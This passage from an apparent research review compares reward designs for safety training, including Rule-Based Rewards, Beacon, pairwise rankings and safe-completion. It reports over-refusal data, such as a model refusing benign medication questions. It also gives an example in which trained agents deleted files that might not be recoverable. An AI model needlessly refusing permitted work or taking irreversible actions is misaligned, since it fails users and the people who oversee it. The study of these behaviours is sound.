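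Beacon, the proposed remedy, makes four changes. It trains on the 75% of answers that contrast most strongly within their group. On harmful requests, it also trains the model to reproduce a prepared safe answer, so the model has a safe example to learn from even when all its own attempts are unsafe. The other two changes protect harmless requests and are more directly relevant to the refusal score.

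One is a reward that depends on the category of the request. A reward model scores each response for safety ($r_s$), usefulness ($r_u$) and honesty ($r_o$), and a correctly formatted response earns

$$R = \begin{cases} r_s & \text{on a harmful request} \\ \min\left(r_s,\ \dfrac{r_s + r_u + r_o}{3}\right) & \text{on a harmless request} \end{cases}$$

On harmful requests only safety counts, so a refusal can earn full marks. On harmless requests safety alone is not enough, but a needless refusal that was perfectly safe, perfectly honest and completely useless would still earn 2/3. With that value, and with 1 for a correct refusal or a perfect answer and 0 for a harmful answer, the formula from the previous section gives a break-even probability of 25%, compared with 50% under the pure scheme.

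The last change offsets some of this caution. On top of GRPO's usual penalties, Beacon adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but only on harmless requests. The models answered almost all of XSTest's safe questions before training, so keeping them close to their original behavior encourages them to answer. Beacon doesn't apply the extra penalty to harmful requests, because there the developer wants to change the original model's behavior.

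### What happened to needless refusals

Chen and colleagues compared Beacon with several other methods on four models. The table gives the share of XSTest's safe questions that each model refused. "Direct refusals" means supervised fine-tuning on examples of plain refusals.

| Model | At the start | Direct refusals | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 32.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
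| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 37.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.2% | 43.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4% | 50.0% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

The last row has the widest range. That model refused one of 250 safe questions at first, 125 after fine-tuning on direct refusals, 64 after plain GRPO, and one after Beacon. Fine-tuning on direct refusals increased over-refusal the most on every model, and it uses no reward, so over-refusal does not have to come from the score a refusal gets.

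Plain GRPO barely raised over-refusal on the Qwen3 models, perhaps because it had little effect on their safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it lowered the rate of harmful answers by 6 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 7 for Qwen3-8B. The drops were 25 and 34 points for the DeepSeek models, and over-refusal rose more where the drop was larger. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that stronger safety training also makes models refuse more harmless requests unless something prevents it.

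Further runs on Qwen3-8B support this. With answer filtering alone, the model refused 10.2% of XSTest's safe questions. Adding the prepared safe answers raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests during training from 24% to 50%, but it also raised over-refusal to 14.4%. With filtering and prepared answers both in place, adding the category-dependent reward cut over-refusal to 6.6%, adding the extra drift penalty instead cut it to 7.8%, and adding both cut it to 1.2%. The reward and the penalty thus contributed about equally, and neither was enough alone.

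The paper's average safety errors for these runs are harder to use. In the main results, this average is the mean of four rates, which are over-refusal and harmful answers on each of three test sets. A run with 14.4% over-refusal would then average at least 3.6%, but the paper lists 2.36%.

Beacon was also not the safest method on every test. On HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B gave harmful answers to 20.9% of requests after Beacon and 18.8% after plain GRPO. On WildJailbreak, another set of harmful requests, Beacon did much better, at 3.1% against 12.4%. The results show that a model can earn the top safety score on harmful requests in training without starting to refuse plainly harmless ones. They are weaker evidence about dual-use requests, since XSTest's safe questions only sound dangerous and the original models already answered nearly all of them.

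Researchers who count only refusals of harmful requests can miss a rise in needless refusals. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a single general reward model. The trained model's score on AIR-Bench, a test that counts refusals as safe, rose from 0.26 to 0.66. They did not measure needless refusals, so the model may have become more selective or may have refused more of everything. They took their training requests from the STAR-1 dataset. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, models fine-tuned on STAR-1's example answers refused between 2.4% and 12% of XSTest's safe questions.

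### Who decides which refusals are correct

Giving full marks for a correct refusal requires a list of requests that should be refused. Nous Research's list is much shorter than most. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. A refusal lowers the score in 29 categories and raises it in only three: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm.

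Hermes 4, the company's own model, scored 57.1 on RefusalBench when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5 scored 11.3, and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, scored 4.8. OpenAI would probably consider many of its models' refusals correct, so RefusalBench measures agreement with one company's policy, as does any test that counts refusals as right or wrong.

Nous Research trained Hermes 4 on example conversations, not on these scores. But the team built RefusalBench in its reinforcement learning software, and it points out that a training environment and an evaluation are the same kind of program. If another developer used RefusalBench as a reward, the model would get full marks for refusing in three categories and for complying in the other 29. The scoring rule would be the same as OpenAI's, but the resulting model would be very different. The choice of which requests to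 label for refusal affects a model's behavior at least as much as the score for a correct refusal.

### Two wordings of one request

The main objection is that these scores encourage abrupt changes in behavior for requests near the boundary. Yuan and colleagues call refusal training brittle when the user's intent is unclear, as in o3's opposite replies to the two wordings of the firework question. In the example above, with a grader that looks for refusals, the model gets the highest expected score by answering in full when the probability of the harmful label is 45% and by refusing when it is 50%. A few words can shift the estimate that far, even though the user and the information are the same.

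Defenders of the view reply that the model needs better labels and more practice near the boundary. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* offers some evidence. Its harmless training requests included up to 1,000 from OR-Bench that sound toxic but aren't, and the general reward model rewarded helping with them. Versions trained with these requests refused less than versions trained without them and were about as safe. XSTest's safe questions were also more clearly separated from attack prompts in the trained model's internal activity than in that of models trained by other methods, which suggests the model had become better at recognizing harmless requests.

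This reply works for requests that have a correct label which the model fails to see. OR-Bench used a language model to rewrite harmful requests until they were harmless, so "harmless" is the right label for nearly all of them. The firework question is different because the display crew and the bomb builder may send the same words. Whichever label the developer picks, training gives full marks either for refusing the crew or for giving the bomb builder the specifications. More examples won't fix that. A grader that checks for harm instead of refusals would help, because a safe partial answer could then earn full marks under either label if the general reward model also scores it highly. But the developer would then be scoring the answer's content, and refusing would no longer earn anything by itself.

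## View two: refusals take a place in a ranking of responses

On the second view, the developer ranks the responses to each kind of request, then sets the rewards to follow that ranking. Correct refusals can therefore earn different rewards. Under a scheme that gives every correct refusal the full reward of 1, a one-line apology and a lecture on the user's morals earn the same reward when the user asks for bomb instructions.

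The argument for ranking is that people agree more easily on the order of responses than on their scores. A safety team will probably agree that a brief refusal of the bomb request is better than a preachy one, and that either is better than giving instructions. The team would find it much harder to agree on whether the preachy refusal should score 0.9 or 0.6.

### From a written policy to five classes

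The best-known method of this kind is Rule-Based Rewards, which Mu and colleagues published in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since GPT-4's launch.

The method starts from two policies. A content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behavior policy then assigns one of three response types to each category. Requests for criminal advice should get a hard refusal with a brief apology. Requests about ways to harm oneself should get a soft refusal, which declines but also acknowledges how the user feels and encourages them to seek help. Safe requests should get compliance.

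The grader checks 21 yes-or-no propositions drawn from these policies. The same trait can count for an answer on one kind of request and against it on another. For example, a soft refusal has to encourage the user to seek professional help, but doing so in a hard refusal is a flaw.

Combinations of propositions place each answer in one of five classes, which run from best to worst:

1. ideal
2. acceptable, but with flaws of style
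3. unacceptable, though logical and free of disallowed content
4. illogical
5. containing disallowed content

The grader gives a probability for each proposition, so an answer belongs to each class to some degree. For each class, the method multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then scales the five results to add up to 1.

The firework question from the first section shows how much depends on the response type. Under the paper's rules, the answers would rank roughly as follows:

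| Answer | If the policy calls for a hard refusal | If the policy calls for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Ideal | Unacceptable |
| Refusal with redirection | Below ideal | Unacceptable |
| Partial answer | Unacceptable | Below ideal |
| Full answer | Disallowed content | Ideal |

The hard refusal is the best answer in one column, while in the other it ranks above only nonsense and disallowed content. The redirection ranks below the bare refusal in the first column because the rules for hard refusals don't allow anything beyond the refusal. GPT-5's offer to draft a checklist for the supplier would therefore count against it. A year later, Yuan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, ranked redirection above a bare refusal when they rated helpfulness.

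### Fitting the rewards to the order

The total reward for an answer is

$$R = r_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $r_{\text{help}}$ is the helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and $w_i$ is its weight. There are 20 such features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues needed answers whose order they already knew, so they had a model write them. A request that calls for a hard refusal, for example, got one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws and one answer with disallowed content. The weights then minimize a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which one answer should rank above the other:

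$$\text{loss} = \max\bigl(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model scores three answers to the bomb request as in the second column below. The scores are invented, but the pattern is realistic, because the team's helpfulness model did not separate good refusals from disallowed answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Adjustment from the rules | Total reward |
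|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Full instructions | 3.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 |

Without the adjustments, the brief refusal scores 0.2 lower than the judgmental one, so that pair has a loss of 1.2. The other two pairs have losses of 3.0 and 2.8. With the adjustments, every loss is zero.

An adjustment of −10 for the full instructions would also bring the loss to zero, so the order alone does not determine the rewards. Mu and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which favors the smallest adjustments that produce the right order. They also tried setting the weights by hand, which generally led to more needless refusals.

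Since there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests of each kind are enough. The developer can check the reward before training the model by counting how often a flawed answer outscores the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons on hard-refusal requests and 1.5% on requests that called for compliance. With the smallest, the rates were 5% and 33%. A weak grader thus makes most of its mistakes on safe requests. Models trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests, while their safety stayed about the same.

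### Fewer needless refusals, at some cost in safety

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first was trained only for helpfulness, the second was also trained on safety comparisons by human annotators, and the third was trained with the rules. Members of the team then judged the answers without knowing which model produced them.

| Training reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
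|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules scored 2.7 percentage points lower than the human data on safety and 12.3 points higher on safe requests. The paper's summary measure, an F1 score, weights the two columns equally. The rules score highest on it, at 97.1, against 95.8 for helpfulness only and 91.7 for human data. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse than needless refusals might choose the human data instead.

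The safety gap is also larger than it looks in the table. The paper's safety figure is the share of all answers that contain no disallowed content, but only 70 of the 353 requests should have been refused. If all the unsafe answers were replies to those 70, the model trained with rules failed on about one in seven of them. A larger test used 790 real user requests that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier, rated 14% of the answers unsafe after training for helpfulness only, 5% after training with the rules, and 1% after training on human data.

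The human data may not have been the strongest possible comparison, since the team had to repair it after training with a first reward model led a model to refuse everything. But adding the rules to the reward model trained on the repaired data also cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points on a medium-sized model.

The method needed only 518 hand-labeled answers, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions. If the policy changes, developers have to write new rules and redo the fit, whereas with a method that relies on human comparisons, they may have to collect the comparisons again.

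### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: an order without response types

Rule-Based Rewards needs to know what kind of response a request calls for before it can rank anything. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025), the safety report on an earlier model from the company that makes Claude, describes an order that does without this step. Anthropic wrote prompts of varying harmfulness and generated several answers to each. Classifiers scored every answer for refusal, for violations of the company's response policies and for helpfulness. Two rules then decided which answer in a pair was better:

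- If at least one answer violates the policies, the one that violates them least wins.
- If neither does, the more helpful and less refusing answer wins.

The reward model learned from these pairs. A refusal ranks above any answer that breaks the policies and below almost any answer that follows them. If the policies forbid the firework specifications, the order from best to worst is probably the partial answer, the redirection, the hard refusal and the full answer. If they allow the specifications, the full answer moves from last to first and the others keep their order. A refusal therefore ranks first only when every alternative would break the policies, as with a request for a nerve agent recipe.

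Anthropic changed its tests in the same way. It had labeled each prompt as one to answer or one to refuse, which penalized a model for helping safely with a prompt labeled harmful. In the new test, Anthropic prompts another model for several answers that are as helpful as possible. If any of them helps without breaking the policies, a refusal counts as unnecessary.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor on Anthropic's internal tests, or 31% fewer when it reasoned at length before answering. The system card calls the training on these pairs an important part of the change, but the two models differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from ranking the responses. The card describes the rate of policy violations only as low.

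*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses similar rules in its "safe-first" baseline, which picks the more helpful answer when both are harmless and otherwise follows the preference for harmlessness. Anthropic's first rule also requires judging which violation is worse. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a reward model to make such judgments, and the model ordered pairs by severity more accurately than the models it was compared with. But most of the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result may not hold for other kinds of violation.

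### One ranking for every request

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, also use a single order for all requests, but they include the harmful answers in it:

1. safe and helpful
2. safe but unhelpful, which includes most refusals
3. harmful and unhelpful
4. harmful and helpful

Harmful answers get worse as they become more helpful, because a detailed answer gives an attacker more to work with.

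The method trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Each pair comes with a label for which answer is more helpful and a label for whether each is safe. From these, a formula sets a target for how strongly training should favor the more helpful answer:

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}S_{\text{more}} - \tfrac{1}{2}S_{\text{less}} - \alpha$$

$S_{\text{more}}$ is 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if it isn't, and $S_{\text{less}}$ is defined the same way for the less helpful one. The constant α is 0.5 in the main experiments.

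| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

A negative target means training should favor the less helpful answer. A refusal should therefore score 0.5 below safe help and 1.0 above harmful help. These two targets imply a gap of 1.5 between safe and harmful help, but the table sets that gap at 1.0, so training can't meet all three targets exactly.

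Zhang and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with one answer of each kind, and the model learned the intended order. We can also calculate a refusal's position from their six pairs. If harmful help is at 0 and safe help is at 1, the scores that best fit the targets put the refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, at 0.8 and the harmful, unhelpful answer at 0.2. A refusal at 0.8 gives a break-even probability of 20%. Setting α to 0 lowers the refusal to 0.5, raises the break-even probability to 50%, and moves the harmful, unhelpful answer to last place.

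The main experiment fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. DPO and IPO are standard methods of training on pairs of responses. The helpfulness score comes from AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

| Training pairs and method | Harmless answers to harmful prompts | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs, DPO | 62.9% | 11.0 |
| Safety pairs, DPO | 96.9% | 4.3 |
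| Both, DPO | 39.7% | 14.7 |
| Both, IPO | 89.8% | 13.2 |
| Both, single ranking | 95.2% | 13.3 |

Training with the ranking was far safer than DPO with the same mix of pairs, but IPO achieved most of that improvement without the ranking. The full method also drew equal numbers of helpfulness and safety pairs in each training step. Without this balancing and with α at 0, 88.8% of the ranking-trained model's answers were harmless, slightly fewer than with IPO, although its helpfulness score rose to 15.6. These results also provide little evidence about needless refusals, because models rarely refuse ordinary instructions.

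### Checklists with fixed scores

Some later methods keep the checklist from Mu and colleagues' Rule-Based Rewards but set the scores directly instead of fitting them to a ranking. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* cites Rule-Based Rewards as the basis for its method. Its scores gave a break-even of 40% in an earlier section.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that act through tools such as file systems and web searches. GPT-5.1 wrote a separate checklist, or rubric, for each training task. Each rubric covered the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the safety of the final response and helpfulness. Programs can check nearly all the items, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool. The method needs a judge model only to decide whether the agent refused.

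The weights depend on the kind of task. When all four parts apply, helpfulness makes up 67% of the total weight on benign tasks and 29% on sensitive ones, where the goal is legitimate but a mistake could do harm. Helpfulness has no weight on harmful tasks.

Loye and colleagues compared the rubrics with a simpler reward, given for refusing harmful tasks without using any tools and for using tools on other tasks. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score across four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 24.2% with the simple reward and to 15.9% with the rubrics. Accuracy on a test of tool use fell from 83.7% to about 80% with both. The rubrics' advantage was much smaller on Qwen3-14B, where the risk score was 26.4% with the simple reward and 24.8% with the rubrics.

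When a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files", the model trained with rubrics asked for confirmation first, while most of the other trained models deleted files that might have been impossible to recover. A reward that only distinguishes refusing from acting has no separate category for asking for confirmation.

A checklist can also reward the wrong refusals. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises its rubric during training and keeps a record of earlier changes, found a model refusing common questions about taking medication as prescribed. The refusals recommended a consultation and used cautious language, so they still earned points for safety. The record showed that a broad penalty on refusals had already led to worse answers about risky doses, so the system penalized a refusal only if the question was clearly benign and the refusal offered no next steps and no reason for sending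 the user elsewhere. It also added points for giving standard guidance and explaining when to seek help.

### Requests that fit no category

Fixed rankings work best when everyone agrees on the type of request. Mu and colleagues limit their claims to behavior that developers can separate into explicit, easily judged rules. Even in their four content areas, the categories were not always clear. Human labels agreed with 85% of the automatic labels for compliance and 90% of those for hard refusal. A wrong label can reverse the ranking, so that training rewards the answer it should discourage.

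Better labeling can't settle dual-use requests such as the firework question. One remedy is a separate category for ambiguous requests, but the developer must then decide which response should rank highest in it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies requests that come with images, describes two schemes. In the first, refusing an ambiguous request earned 2.0 and answering earned 0.5, so the model had a reason to refuse regardless of what the image showed. The second lowered the refusal reward to −0.2 and kept the answer reward at 0.5, so answering earned more on every ambiguous request.

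More specific rules are another possible remedy. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of 3,489 test prompts. Each rubric lists the harms an answer could cause, along with exemptions such as general discussion of a concept or common legal knowledge. A judge using these rubrics agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 236 sampled answers, compared with about 87% when it used either a general safety instruction or rules for the whole category.

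For the firework question, such a rubric could forbid the specifications but allow a general account of how display crews work. A grader could then accept a partial answer without deciding who is asking. But Li and colleagues used the rubrics to test finished models, not to train them. They also built their prompts around harmful requests, so the agreement figures don't show that people would agree on rubrics for dual-use requests.

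Even a good rubric may not settle whether a refusal should rank above or below a full answer. People may agree on the order for each user separately and still disagree on the order for the request, because they disagree about how likely harm is and how much it matters. Ranking a safe partial answer above both makes this disagreement less important, since a model that learns to give the partial answer no longer has to choose between the other two.

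## View three: score the safety and helpfulness of the answer, whatever its form

On the third view, the developer gives the text of each answer two scores, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and scores refusals the same way as any other answer. In most of the methods so far, the developer first decides whether a request, such as the firework question, calls for a refusal, and then sets the rewards based on that decision.

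OpenAI introduced this approach, called safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025 and used it for both the reasoning and chat versions of the model. It builds on deliberative alignment, the safety training method used for o1 and o3. Every safety-related training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of which outputs are safe. The model first learns from example answers and then from rewards.

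### Three response modes

To produce the examples for o1 and o3, OpenAI told a model to decide whether to comply or refuse and then to answer accordingly. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced that choice with three modes:

- **Direct answer:** a full reply, for requests that are harmless and carry no material risk.
- **Safe-completion:** general guidance without operational detail, for content that the policy restricts but does not forbid outright.
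- **Refusal with redirection:** a reason and alternatives, for requests that the model can't safely fulfill even in part.

OpenAI uses "safe-completion" to name both the middle mode and the whole method. The list of modes doesn't include hard refusals, so a model that has learned these modes should rarely write one, even before reinforcement learning begins.

In one training example, a user wants to pay for a pack of gum and walk out of the shop with earbuds hidden in a bag. The model answer declines to advise on theft, mentions the ethical problem and the legal consequences, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. Under Rule-Based Rewards, the sentences beyond the refusal would have counted as flaws.

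### From "advice or instructions" to "meaningful facilitation"

Scoring outputs also required a different policy. Under OpenAI's earlier rule on illicit behavior, the model had to refuse any prompt that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. If a grader had applied that rule to answers, it could have failed a broad description of how car thieves work along with a step-by-step guide, and training would not have taught the model to distinguish them.

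The new threshold is meaningful facilitation, meaning that an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A grader checks whether the answer gives procedural guidance, helps with troubleshooting, discloses sensitive data or supplies ideas. Highly actionable or targeted help counts as unsafe, while general information counts as safe. OpenAI classes requests close to the threshold as "allowed (with restrictions)". The question about car thieves is one of these, and the model may answer it with a broad overview of commonly known methods.

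Yuan and colleagues think the old rule suited early models that did not reason before answering, such as GPT-4 at its launch in 2023. A reasoning model can work out which parts of an answer to leave out, so refusing the whole request wastes some of its ability.

The policy still considers the user's intent, but only when the user clearly states a harmful purpose, such as wanting to blow up a building. The model should then politely decline, even if the requested information is general enough to be allowed. A bomb builder can avoid this exception by not mentioning the plan, in which case the policy relies on its limit on detail to prevent harm.

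### Multiplying the two scores

During reinforcement learning, two reward models read the request and the final answer, but not the reasoning that led to it. One gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy earns 1, a severe or definite violation earns 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

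$$r = h \times s$$

An answer can be helpful in two ways. Direct helpfulness is how well it does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example by offering relevant alternatives or clearly explaining why the model is declining. The helpfulness model gives a single score, which is high if the answer is helpful in either way.

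The scores below are invented, but they show how the formula would rank answers to the firework question.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with redirection | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Hard refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The full answer loses four fifths of its value because of its low safety score, so the partial answer scores higher. The grader did not have to decide who was asking. If the user had announced a plan to blow up a building, a grader applying the exception would give the partial answer a safety score near 0, and the redirection would score highest.

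GPT-5 answered the firework question with a redirection. In its reasoning, it classified the requested figures as highly actionable instructions on explosives, then looked for safe help to offer instead. The formula also supports this choice if the redirection is helpful enough. With a helpfulness score of 0.65, it would score higher than the partial answer in the table.

Multiplying the two scores, unlike averaging them, gives bomb instructions no credit for being well written. It also makes extra helpfulness worth more in safer answers. Raising the helpfulness score by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward of a fully safe answer, but only 0.02 to that of an answer with a safety score of 0.2.

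The same formula strongly discourages hard refusals. If the four answers in the table formed one group in GRPO, their average reward would be 0.30, and their advantages would be about +1.5 for the partial answer, +0.2 for the redirection, −0.5 for the full answer, and −1.2 for the hard refusal. Training would therefore push the model away from the hard refusal more strongly than from the full answer, which gives the firework specifications.

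### How low a refusal can score

A completely useless refusal earns 0, the same as a severe violation. If a user asks for a nerve agent recipe, a bare "I can't help with that" therefore earns barely more than the recipe would. A scheme that gives full marks for correct refusals would put these two responses at opposite ends of the scale.

The formula also cannot score a more severe violation below a less severe one. A nerve agent recipe and a guide to picking a neighbor's lock both earn 0 if the safety model classifies both as definite violations. Under other schemes, the developer can set the reward for harm at −1 or −10. This formula fixes the lowest reward at 0, so a developer who wants a more cautious model has to raise the reward for refusals or make the safety model stricter.

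Suppose the model can only answer fully or refuse, and a full answer has a helpfulness score of 1. The full answer's expected reward is then its expected safety score, and the reward for a safe refusal is its helpfulness score. The model should therefore answer whenever the full answer's expected safety score is higher than the refusal's helpfulness score.

If the answer can only be perfectly safe or a severe violation, the refusal position equals the refusal's helpfulness score, and the break-even probability is 1 minus that score.

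| Helpfulness score of the refusal | Break-even probability of a severe violation |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

If a refusal scores 0.3, training favors answering until the risk of a severe violation reaches 70%. To lower that threshold to 10%, the helpfulness model would have to score a refusal almost as high as a complete answer.

Yuan and colleagues don't report what refusals typically earn in training, but their four-point scale for grading finished models suggests roughly what the values might be. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it gives a hard refusal 0, general safety advice 0.33 and a reply with concrete alternatives 0.67. The break-even probabilities would then be 100%, 67% and 33%. On such a scale, a model's caution would depend on how good a redirection it can write, which has little to do with how dangerous the request is.

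Multiplying the scores can also favor a minor violation over an answer that follows the policy. A full answer with a safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, which beats a redirection at 0.35, even though the method is meant to maximize helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy. Anthropic's ranking for Claude 3.7 Sonnet places any answer that follows the policy above any that breaks it, so the redirection would come first. OpenAI could get closer to that result by scoring the same violation at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

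The method makes these problems less serious than they look. A refusal can earn indirect helpfulness, so the tie at zero affects only refusals that offer nothing helpful. For the nerve agent request, the model can earn 0.35 by explaining its refusal and redirecting the user, which it has already learned to do from the examples.

A partial answer is usually also possible. If it reliably earns 0.6, the model should stop giving full answers once the risk of a severe violation passes 40%, not 70%.

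The risk in these calculations also comes only from the model's uncertainty about its grade. The safety model will probably give the firework specifications a similar score every time, and a model that has learned the policy can predict that score. It then compares 0.2 for answering with 0.35 for refusing, and refuses. The 70% threshold matters when the model can't tell whether an answer complies with the policy.

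These replies don't help much when a request has no useful safe portion. A stranger's home address, for example, has no general version. If the model is unsure whether the policy protects that address, it must either give the address or refuse, and the helpfulness score of the refusal determines how much risk the model should take.

### The matched models

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a set-up similar to that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same mix of other training data after pretraining, but one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety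 training.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Two thirds concerned illicit behavior, and the rest hate, sensitive information or erotic content. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. It also classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, though it had some tendency to call arguably dual-use prompts malicious.

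| Type of prompt | Safety, matched pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, matched pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The method's supporters would predict the safety gain on dual-use prompts, and it appears in both comparisons. The gain on malicious prompts appears only in the comparison of o3 with GPT-5. GPT-5's other advantages may explain it, or the method may work better in stronger models, as the researchers suggest.

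On malicious prompts about illicit behavior, the matched model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than its counterpart, plausibly because a model that tries to say something useful to a malicious user has more chances to reveal too much than one that says nothing. The researchers think the additional failures were probably minor.

The helpfulness figures should be read with care because they cover only safe answers. Suppose a refusal-trained model gets ten dual-use requests, answers five in full and refuses the other five. If the grader marks the full answers unsafe, only the refusals count towards helpfulness, and the model averages 1. A model that gives safe partial answers to all ten averages 3. This comparison is fair if unsafe help is worth nothing, but it leaves out the five users who got everything they asked for. The two averages also come from different sets of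 requests.

The rating scale also favors the new method on malicious prompts, because it places safety advice and concrete alternatives above a hard refusal. The gain of more than one point therefore shows that the model learned to replace hard refusals, as OpenAI trained it to do, but it is weaker evidence that users got something they wanted.

The experiments also don't show which part of the method produced the gains, because the refusal-trained model differed from its counterpart in both the example answers and the reward. A developer who kept the old examples and only changed the reward to the product of the safety and helpfulness scores might get a different result.

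### How harmful the failures were

Yuan and colleagues also had a separate grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rate the potential harm of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on its severity and likelihood. In both pairs, the model with safe-completion training had a smaller share of its unsafe answers rated moderate or high.

This share could fall because a model produced more minor violations, which would not be an improvement. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with all answers in the denominator, and the results still shifted toward less severe harm. The graded safety score could explain the shift. It gives minor violations 0.5 instead of 0, so a model that is going to break the policy gets a higher score if it leaves out the worst details.

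A second test used 620 prompts related to biological risk. Full answers to most of them could include dangerous detail, but some were harmless and only sounded risky, to check for over-refusal. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model scored the same on safety and about half a point higher on helpfulness.

GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3 on these prompts. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% had moderate or high potential harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. Since GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, the share of all its answers with moderate or high potential harm was at least 65% lower than o3's. Some of that difference may again come from GPT-5's other improvements.

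### What human reviewers preferred

OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models on it and scored the results with its own graders. Outside reviewers provide a partial check. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five people compared two anonymous answers side by side and judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Matched model, refusal training | Matched model, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
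|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In the matched pair, the average safety rating rose only from 2.51 to 2.57 on a scale from 0 to 3, but the share of answers with the lowest rating fell by a third. Between o3 and GPT-5, it fell by half. The reviewers also favored the safe-completion models when choosing which answer better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm.

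These helpfulness results are more convincing than the automatic ones. They include unsafe answers, so a refusal-trained model gets credit for its full replies, and the reviewers did not have to use a scale that ranks redirections above hard refusals. The safety ratings are less certain. Yuan and colleagues describe the reviewers as people with a strong record on knowledge work, not as specialists in weapons or computer security, and a non-specialist may miss the detail that makes a technical answer dangerous. The reviewers were also judging answers to other people's requests, and someone who needed the firework specifications might be less pleased with a checklist.

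### OpenAI's system cards since GPT-5

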